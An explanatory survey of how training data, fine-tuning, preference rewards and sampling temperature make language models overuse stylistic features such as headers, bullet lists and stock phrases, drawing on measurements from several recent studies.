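# How training data and rewards shape the style a language model writes in

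## What a style is and how a language model is trained

A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability, picking one piece, and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then train it again to answer requests. The model could then answer most requests in many styles, but many models repeatedly use a few features, such as headers, bulleted lists, bold labels and certain stock words.

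*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, shows how two versions of one model answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both versions belong to Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The earlier version, trained on example answers, wrote four plain paragraphs. The later version, which had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, wrote a short introduction, then five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The two answers contained much the same information, and the prompt had not asked for a list.

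### Telling style from content

Researchers who build programs to rewrite text in a new style have never agreed on what style is, according to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of that field. For most purposes, a feature of a text is a matter of style if changing it leaves the meaning roughly the same. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, makes the same distinction and counts vocabulary, sentence length, the order of arguments and boilerplate phrases as style. Punctuation, layout, length and tone are usually style too.

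Style is easy to separate from content when the same points can be written as a list or as prose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how automatic judges of text respond to style. One of their examples compares two answers about the benefits of exercise. The first names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the second numbers the same three benefits. Two answers that differ in only one feature form a counterfactual pair. If a judge consistently picks the numbered version, the numbers must be the reason, because nothing else has changed.

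Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature are hard to make. A language model that rewrites an answer as a list may also change the wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, so that both had the side effects of rewriting. Even then, changing some features also changes the content. In their example for length, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. A reader who picks the long answer may just want the extra facts.

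Arithmetic is a borderline case. A model asked how many eggs there are in 17 boxes of 24 can reason in words or write a two-line program. The answer is 408 either way, so by the test the choice between words and code is one of style. But a model's earlier tokens affect its later ones, and one method may lead to more mistakes than the other. A reward for correct answers can then favour code, or words, even if nobody has a view on which looks better.

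Flattery is even harder to classify as style or content. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a flat statement about the benefits of exercise with an answer that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the question as insightful. Much of the difference is tone, but the second answer also claims that the question was a good one and drops the first answer's appeal to research. Style and content are harder to separate when the user has stated an opinion. In one of the sample queries, the user suggests that modern art is "just lazy" compared to classical techniques, and an answer that agrees makes a different claim from one that disagrees.

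Older work on sentiment contains the same dispute. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review, lists changing positive sentiment to negative among the field's most popular benchmarks, but notes that sentiment may not be style at all. It seems best to treat the warm wording in flattery as style and agreement with a claim as content, even when one sentence does both.

### Favouring a style, compared with what?

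A model favours a style when it produces the style with higher probability than a stated comparison. Without the comparison the statement has no definite meaning. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, writes the comparison as an amplification ratio:

AR(f) = P_M(f) / P_C(f)

P_M(f) is the rate of feature f in the model's output, and P_C(f) is its rate in a comparison body of text. The ratio P_M(f)/P_C(f) is 1 if the model uses the feature as often as the comparison text does, 3 if it uses the feature three times as often, and below 1 if it uses the feature less often.

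When a feature's rate in a model's output is divided by its rate in a training corpus, the choice of corpus can affect the ratio more than the model does. In Mahapatra's most extreme result, a small instruction-tuned OLMo model produced headers at about 2,100 times their rate in Dolma, a training corpus where that rate is 0.000042%. In The Pile, another training corpus, the rate is 0.034%, some 800 times higher, so dividing the same output by The Pile's rate gives a ratio of about 2.6. The model wrote a little under one header per thousand words, which does not sound especially strange.

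Comparing a model's writing with a whole training corpus also confuses differences in style with differences in genre. Mahapatra asked the models for analytical essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, but a training corpus contains many other kinds of text. Such essays have more headers no matter who writes them, and Mahapatra lists this difference in context as one cause of the large ratios.

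Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, avoided the problem by comparing models with human text of the same kind. They took 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human writers, and the word "tapestry" 155 times as often. The ratio for "tapestry" would change if the sample held more fiction, because the word is unremarkable in a novel but stands out in a news report.

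The most useful way to learn how a stage of training affects a model's style is to compare the model before and after that stage. Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama 3 models used stylistic features at close to human rates before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, but moved away from those rates afterward. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) also found that the model closest to human writing was a Llama model without instruction tuning.

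Mahapatra reached the opposite conclusion, that tuning makes no significant difference, but compared only four pairs of models. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, in one case thirteenfold. With results this uneven, the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

Tuning can also make a model use a stylistic feature less. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted uses of markdown, the plain-text notation for headers, bullets and bold type, in essays by Llama 3.1 8B. The untuned version produced 28 in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version 5 in about 9,200. Among twelve tuned models asked for an essay, the rate ranged from 0 to 6.27 markdown features per thousand words.

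Whether a language model overuses em dashes depends on the human writing it is compared with. In Freeburg's counts, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per thousand words, over three times the average of eight published human essays. But the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1 used em dashes more often than most of them and less often than one.

### The stages of training

**Pretraining.** A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which makes every stage of its model's training public, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining.

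The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to answer requests. Lambert gave the largest Llama 3.1 base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. A Tülu 3 model answered in two sentences.

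A recent model labeled "base" may already have been trained on text that looks like an assistant's. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on another 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers call this stage and everything after it post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the text, so that the model learns from prompts paired with example answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, and about a million for Tülu 3. Most of the Tülu 3 answers came from other language models and carried those models' styles. Some researchers think this sort of training changes little except style.

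**Preference data and reward models.** An example answer shows the model something to imitate, but it gives no hint of what would have been worse. Preference data fill the gap. Each item consists of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which of them a person, or another model, preferred. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

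P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's until the formula fits the labels as well as it can.

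This procedure does not separate style from substance. If answers with lists won more often than answers without them, a bonus for lists helps the scores fit those results, even if the answers with lists won only because they were more careful. The difference in score between a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ only in whether they use a list, shows the size of the bonus.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Each score covers the whole answer, so when a good explanation laid out in bullets scores high, training reinforces the bullets as well as the explanation.

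**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert's two Tülu 3 answers come from before and after this stage. The answer from after DPO was longer, even though the developers had used a variant designed to control length.

**Verifiable rewards.** In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates an answer, known as a rollout, and a program rather than a reward model checks it, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, calls this program a "deterministic rule-based verifier". Headers and bullets don't raise the reward unless the rule includes them. Tülu 3's training ended with a small run of this kind, on about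 10,000 prompts. Developers have since made the stage much larger, and by 2026 several were training separate specialist models and merging them into one at the end.

**The KL penalty.** A model that chases reward without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers commonly subtract a cost for moving away from the reference model, the one from which this stage of training began:

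maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It grows quickly if the trained model often writes answers that the reference model almost never would. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward.

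**Sampling temperature** is the last influence on style, and it applies after training, when the model writes. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the first token decides whether an answer opens with a list or a paragraph, and the trained probabilities are 60% for a list and 40% for a paragraph. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the setting that Mahapatra used, the probability of a list rises to 64%. At 0.5 it rises to 69%, and close to zero the model almost always opens with a list. At a low temperature, a modest difference in the trained probabilities can therefore look like a fixed habit in the output.

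### A four-step argument

These stages suggest an answer to the question about the lists, in four steps.

1. Training text makes some styles more likely than others before any feedback arrives.
2. Feedback gives some styles a higher reward than others, whether or not anyone intended it.
3. The two combine by multiplication. Training with a KL penalty aims at a model in which each answer's old probability has grown or shrunk by a factor that depends on its reward.
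4. A style that is both common and rewarded therefore comes to dominate.

Suppose a model answers in prose 79% of the time, in lists 20% and in verse 1%, and the reward multiplies the weights of lists and verse by ten but leaves the weight of prose unchanged. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, lists have 69%, prose 27% and verse about 3%. Verse is still rare, even though it received the same reward as lists, because it started at only 1%.

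On this account, a style becomes less common when other styles receive higher rewards, which may be why markdown decreased in Freeburg's Llama comparison. Equally, Meta's example answers may have contained little markdown. Counting markdown features only before and after tuning isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

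## How the frequency of a style in pretraining text becomes a probability

A base model has never received a reward for its style, but it writes in some styles far more often than others because of how pretraining scores its predictions.

### Why a model matches frequencies

For each token in the training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The penalty is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and becomes large as the probability approaches 0. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy.

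Suppose a passage occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed by a header 70 times and by plain text 30 times. If the model gives the header a probability of q, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5. It rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9, because the loss on each of the 30 cases of plain text becomes much larger. The minimum is 0.61, at q = 0.7, which is the frequency of headers after that passage.

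The result holds for any number of possible tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the frequencies in the text and the model's probabilities. Training can't change the constant, so the cross-entropy is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the probabilities match the frequencies. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this as a formal proposition, but adds that no real model can be expected to reach the optimum.

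How close do real models come? Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models, with counts from The Pile, the corpus on which they trained. The target for each string of text was

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

Izzo sampled the strings evenly across frequencies and lengths. For 20% of them, the model's probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly. The best matches were mostly boilerplate, such as code templates, which continue the same way every time. Many of the worst were strings that occur only once or twice, which makes the count itself unreliable.

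The fit was also poor for some very common strings that can continue in many ways. Among common strings, the less predictable the next token was, the further the largest model's probabilities were from the counts, with a correlation of 0.81. This matters for style because choosing a style usually means choosing among several acceptable continuations. But in all four examples of this kind that Izzo prints, the model's probabilities were more spread out than the frequencies in the text. An error in that direction would not make a model overuse a few styles.

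Izzo's counts cover only strings that occur in the training data, and most user requests do not. For a new request, the model has to generalise from passages that resemble it, so "the frequency in the training text" means the frequency in similar contexts.

### The frequency given the context

Pretraining fits the probability of a style given everything that comes before it. The overall frequency of the style in the corpus can be very different. Take an invented corpus in which 3% of the documents explain something, and 60% of those have headers. Of the other documents, 0.2% have headers. The share of all documents with headers is

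0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 0.2% ≈ 2%

Now suppose that 90% of users' requests call for an explanation. A model that has learned both conditional frequencies perfectly will use headers in

0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 0.2% ≈ 54%

of its answers. That is about 27 times the corpus rate, with no reward involved. Compared with human explanations, however, the model doesn't favour headers at all, because it puts them in 60% of its explanations, just as people do.

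Mahapatra calls this effect context shift, and it can also make a style rarer. The Pile, for example, has about six times as many semicolons per token as Dolma, probably because The Pile contains a lot of computer code. A model that writes essays will use semicolons far less often than they appear in The Pile, even if nobody trained it to avoid them.

The 3% and 60% are made up, and the real figures are hard to find. Freeburg points out that GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit all use markdown, and that developers who filter a corpus for well-organised text probably select for markdown as well. But Freeburg says no precise estimate of markdown's share of training corpora is public.

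### What sampling adds

The 54% figure is for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 choice between two tokens becomes about 84/16, because 0.7² = 0.49, 0.3² = 0.09, and 0.49 is about 84% of their sum. If a single token determines whether an explanation has headers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of all answers with headers from 54% to 62%.

A low temperature makes a style more common only if the style is already the most likely option. A style with a 2% chance against a single alternative falls to 0.04% at a temperature of 0.5. If the model used headers at their overall corpus rate regardless of the request, a low temperature would nearly eliminate them. Headers become more common at low temperatures because the context has already made them more likely than not.

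In experiments, temperature has mattered less than this arithmetic might suggest. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and a classifier became only modestly worse at telling its answers from human text as the temperature rose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect of temperature on style. One likely reason is that, for many choices of style, tuned models already give one option a probability near 100%. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raises a 97% chance to 99.9%, a difference no reader would notice.

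The other effect at generation time is self-continuation. As *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes, the context always comes from the corpus during pretraining, but during generation it also includes the model's own earlier tokens. Once the model has written a header, it is continuing a document with headers, so another header becomes more likely.

Researchers have measured this most directly for exact repetition. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of a sentence rose almost steadily with the number of times it had already appeared in the context, and even one repeated token was enough to start the increase. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that initially more probable sentences gained more from repetition. If the same is true of styles, common ones would gain the most. The evidence for styles is indirect, though, because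 a second header contains different words from the first. Mahapatra suggests that headers and lists act as "absorbing" states, which a text rarely leaves once it enters them, but acknowledges having no causal test of this.

A model that continues the style of its own earlier text doesn't necessarily use that style more than its training corpus does. In human documents too, a page with one header usually has several. If a model had learned every conditional frequency exactly and was sampled at a temperature of 1, it would produce the same mix of pages with many headers and pages with none as the corpus has for a given kind of document, and the same average number of headers.

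A low temperature can make a model's lists longer. Suppose each item in a list has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so that lists have five items on average. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80% becomes 94%, and the average list grows to 17 items. Real lists would grow less, since a model can also learn that long lists tend to end. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found a similar pattern for exact repetition, which was strong when the program always picked the most likely token (equivalent to a temperature of zero) and weaker with random sampling.

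Errors can also build up as the model writes, because it was never trained on its own output. At a temperature of 1, though, these errors don't obviously lead to more lists. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which generated text became less predictable as it went on, whereas text stuck in one format should become more predictable.

### Mahapatra's measurements

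Mahapatra measured the combined result in 13 models. Five were base models: Pythia 410M, OLMo 2 1B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five were instruction-tuned: versions of the last four, plus Gemma 2 2B. The other three were commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper's total of 17 includes four small models that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy, entropy regularization.)

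Each model wrote 1,000 texts at a temperature of 0.7 in response to 15 prompts, such as "Analyze the role of regulation in cryptocurrency and blockchain technology." A program counted 24 features: five kinds of punctuation, ten words and stock phrases, three sentence openings, three kinds of layout and three markers of tone. Mahapatra calculated the comparison rates from 100,000 documents, about 30 million tokens, taken from Dolma for the OLMo models and from The Pile for all the others.

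The table gives the amplification ratios for nine of the features.

| Feature | Average ratio, 13 models | Highest ratio | Model with the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 168.5 | 2,097 | OLMo 2 1B, tuned |
| "In conclusion" | 50.5 | 248 | OLMo 2 1B, tuned |
| "Delve into" | 36.6 | 178 | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
| Bullet points | 30.6 | 139 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Numbered lists | 19.5 | 52 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
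| "However" opening a sentence | 3.3 | 8.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
| Hedging words | 0.83 | 1.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Em dashes | 0.18 | 1.3 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Semicolons | 0.03 | 0.1 | OLMo 2 1B, base |

On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from the corpus rate by more than 10%. Context shift alone would produce many such differences.

The average ratio for headers doesn't represent a typical model well, because the scarcity of headers in Dolma greatly inflates the tuned OLMo model's ratio. The other twelve models average about 7.8.

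Pythia is the most informative case because Mahapatra could compare it with its own training corpus. Its average ratio across all features was 1.13, compared with 2.9 to 12.4 for the four newer base models. All five received the same prompts, so context shift doesn't easily explain the gap. Pythia is much smaller than the others and may be worse at recognising what kind of text a prompt calls for. The Pile is only a stand-in for the Llama and Mistral models' training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. The real data may contain more headers and lists. It may also contain text that other language models wrote.

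### Does the AI style arise before tuning?

Mahapatra's conclusion that tuning makes no significant difference rests on the average ratios of the four base models that had a tuned counterpart.

| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |

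A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if tuning had no effect. When a rise of 1,194% gives p = 0.26, the test can hardly detect anything. Mahapatra doesn't name the test, but a t-test across the 24 features would behave this way. If tuning changed only the rate of headers, the average change and its standard error would each be 1/24 of the change in headers. The t statistic would therefore be 1, and p about 0.33, however much more common headers became. The OLMo pair comes close to this case, since headers account for about 87 of the tuned model's 104.6 points.

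The Mistral pair has a further problem, as it sets version 0.3 of the base model against version 0.2 of the tuned one.

A more direct comparison suggests that tuning has a large effect. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their tuned versions the same openings from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the tuned models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

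A detector trained mostly on AI text from tuned models could miss the habits of base models. Anand and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring how much of each continuation matched, word for word, a large body of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human originals matched most, followed by the base models and then the tuned models.

Anand and colleagues gave the base models a human passage to continue, while Mahapatra gave them an instruction to write an essay. A model that has learned conditional frequencies should continue the passage in a human style. It should respond to the instruction in the style of whatever usually follows such instructions in its training text, which may well include headers and bullet points. Mahapatra's results are therefore good evidence that base models can already produce much of the AI style when the prompt makes that style likely,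 but they do little to show that tuning adds nothing.

### AI-written text in the training data

Other language models now write some of the text that follows such an instruction on the web. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama had trained on AI output, so they also tested davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the supply.

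*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which developers take much of their pretraining text. It estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Its growth rates imply that the share was roughly 2% in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. The share was 32.8% for pages in English only and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

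*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. This is the share of pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and a second one for English, then adjusted for false alarms and for AI text that the detectors miss. The adjustment probably explains much of the gap, so the true share is quite uncertain.

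Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew says make up 10% to 15% of each sample. On those pages, a group of typical AI words, including "pivotal" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2026, with nearly all of the rise happening by early 2024.

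A training corpus differs from a web archive because developers combine snapshots from many years, which dilutes recent pages, and discard most of what they collect. FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, covers snapshots only up to June 2025. The filters are meant to remove poor text, but AI text is usually fluent, and even nonsense can get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of two FineWeb snapshots that found one page from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated text. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of AI-written text for the corpora behind the Llama or Mistral models.

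A small amount of AI-written text could still matter if it is concentrated in one context. In the invented corpus, 3% of documents were explanations, and 60% of those had headers. Adding AI-written explanations equal to 1% of the corpus, 90% of them with headers, would raise the share of explanations with headers to 67.5%. The same number of AI-written documents spread across every genre would change that share much less.

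AI-written training text may thus be one reason why the newer base models in Mahapatra's comparison had higher ratios than Pythia, whose corpus dates from 2020. It may also explain why a base model had the highest ratio for "delve into". Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the AI-written pages and one without, and giving both the same requests. Recent base models can still continue human prose in a human style despite their exposure to AI text. In Milička, Marklová and Cvrček's comparison, the Llama base model came closer to human writing than the uncontaminated davinci-002 did.

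## Fine-tuning on example answers

A small set of example answers can greatly change a model's style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. For comparison, Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, almost eight million times as many.

### Why a few examples are enough

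Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same objective as pretraining, so the model still learns to match frequencies. But it moves toward the frequencies in the examples, and does not average them with those of the pretraining corpus. For each example, the loss pushes the score behind every possible next token up or down by

push = (1 if the example has this token, 0 if not) − q

where q is the model's current probability for the token. The number of tokens in the pretraining corpus doesn't appear in the formula. Pretraining enters only through the starting value of q.

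Suppose 70% of the example answers open with a header, while the base model opens with one 10% of the time. If q is the model's current probability of opening with a header, the average push on the header's score during fine-tuning is 0.7 − q. This starts at 0.6 and shrinks to zero as q reaches 0.7.

The examples also match how people will later use the model, since each one is a request followed by an assistant's answer. In the invented corpus of the previous section, 60% of explanations had headers. A thousand example answers without headers could bring the rate in the model's own answers close to zero, even if the model still added headers when it continued a web page.

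### The chat template

Developers usually mark this context with a chat template, which wraps each request in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The markers are very rare in ordinary text, so nearly everything the model learns about them comes from post-training.

If fine-tuning ties a style to the template, removing the template should weaken the style. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five tuned models the same requests twice, once in the full template and once as a bare instruction. For most tasks, it measured variety as the average distance in meaning between several answers to one request, and for open-ended requests, such as writing a news item, as the spread of topics. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, Llama 3 8B's variety score doubled, from 0.19 with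 the template to 0.38 without it. News items also varied more in length and number of sentences without the template, so the effect includes style.

Some of the extra variety probably comes from worse answers, since a model that sometimes fails to treat a request as a request will write more varied text. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model, and leaving out the template when they tested it cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39% to 24%.

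Another version of this model learned from the same examples without a template. Because it was trained on bare instructions, its answers to them should be about as uniform as those of the model with the template. On two of the three story tasks they nearly were, scoring 0.40 against the template model's 0.36 and 0.39 against 0.38. On a set of factual questions they were much more varied, at 0.72 against 0.50. This may be because a bare question also resembles many passages in the pretraining text, which continue in many styles, while a special marker has no other associations.

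### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their success with 1,000 examples that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The researchers chose examples with varied subjects and a uniform style. Three-quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. They removed links and images from the remaining answers but kept lists. Many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledged the question before answering it.

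Human raters judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Adding just 30 sample conversations to the training data greatly improved the model's behaviour in conversations of several turns.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always picking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", which often introduces a list. The two models differed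 most at the start of an answer.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and a base model will also write a list after "Here are some", so a single early token can decide the layout of a whole answer. Comparing ranks also hides changes in probability. If tuning raises the base model's first-choice token from 40% to 99%, the position counts as unchanged, even though a feature that used to appear sometimes now appears almost always.

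Lin and colleagues then gave the base models, without further training, a prompt containing three example answers and some general instructions. The examples affirmed the question, listed points in detail and closed with a summary. In the researchers' own evaluation, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions. The base models could already write in an assistant's style, and the prompt made that style likely.

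Neither result shows that post-training adds only style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. They found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one Llama 3 8B model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in under 1%. A model can evidently win preference tests like the one in *LIMA* through its style even when its answers are wrong. They call *LIMA*'s hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

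Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to have an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score:

C(task at score δ | model) = min { length of program : score ≥ δ }

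The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a model with only pretraining often took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. An ability can thus exist in the base model and still require a long program to bring it out. The three example answers that Lin and colleagues put in the prompt are a very short program, which suggests that bringing out an assistant's style doesn't require a long one.

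Lambert, writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than SFT, objects to the word "superficial". Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it presents, and that readers value a good retelling of familiar material. Many people credit the high scores of Meta's tuned Llama 3 models on Arena, a site where users vote between answers, to their brief and clever style. Lambert's argument is about the value of style, so it is compatible with the finding that a few examples can change it. Lambert and Raghavendra and colleagues dispute how much else post-training does and how much style matters, but neither denies that post-training changes style.

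### Answers written by other models

Developers often take example answers from other language models, as with Tülu 3. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is a form of distillation. The student learns the frequencies in the combined answers, so the rate of a feature f is a weighted average over the teachers:

P(f) = w₁P₁(f) + w₂P₂(f) + …

Here w₁ is the first teacher's share of the answers and P₁(f) is the rate at which it uses the feature. Suppose one teacher opens 60% of its stories with the weather. A student trained only on that teacher's answers learns to do the same. If there are six teachers with equal shares and the other five never open with the weather, the student's rate is 10%. If all six open with the weather 60% of the time, the student's rate stays at 60%.

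Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety a model loses at each stage, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. The versions form three lineages:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked-out answers by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning.
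- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million example answers came from more sources, including three GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning from the answers, then counted distinct word sequences, measured the average distance in meaning between answers, checked whether answers implied or contradicted one another, and estimated the effective number of different answers among the 16.

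The table shows how much the distance in meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed less. Its stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while stories from Think and Instruct did so in over 97%.

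Vocabulary stayed varied while meaning narrowed. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The finished model tells much the same few stories in different words. (Some of the rise in distinct sequences may simply mean that the base model got stuck in repetition more often.)

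The result is therefore mainly about content. None of the four measures counts headers, bullets or stock phrases. A phrase that appears in all 16 answers would barely change the number of distinct sequences if the other words differed. Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers can search them for more specific patterns, such as the names that recur in the model's stories.

Some of the lost variety was variety among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

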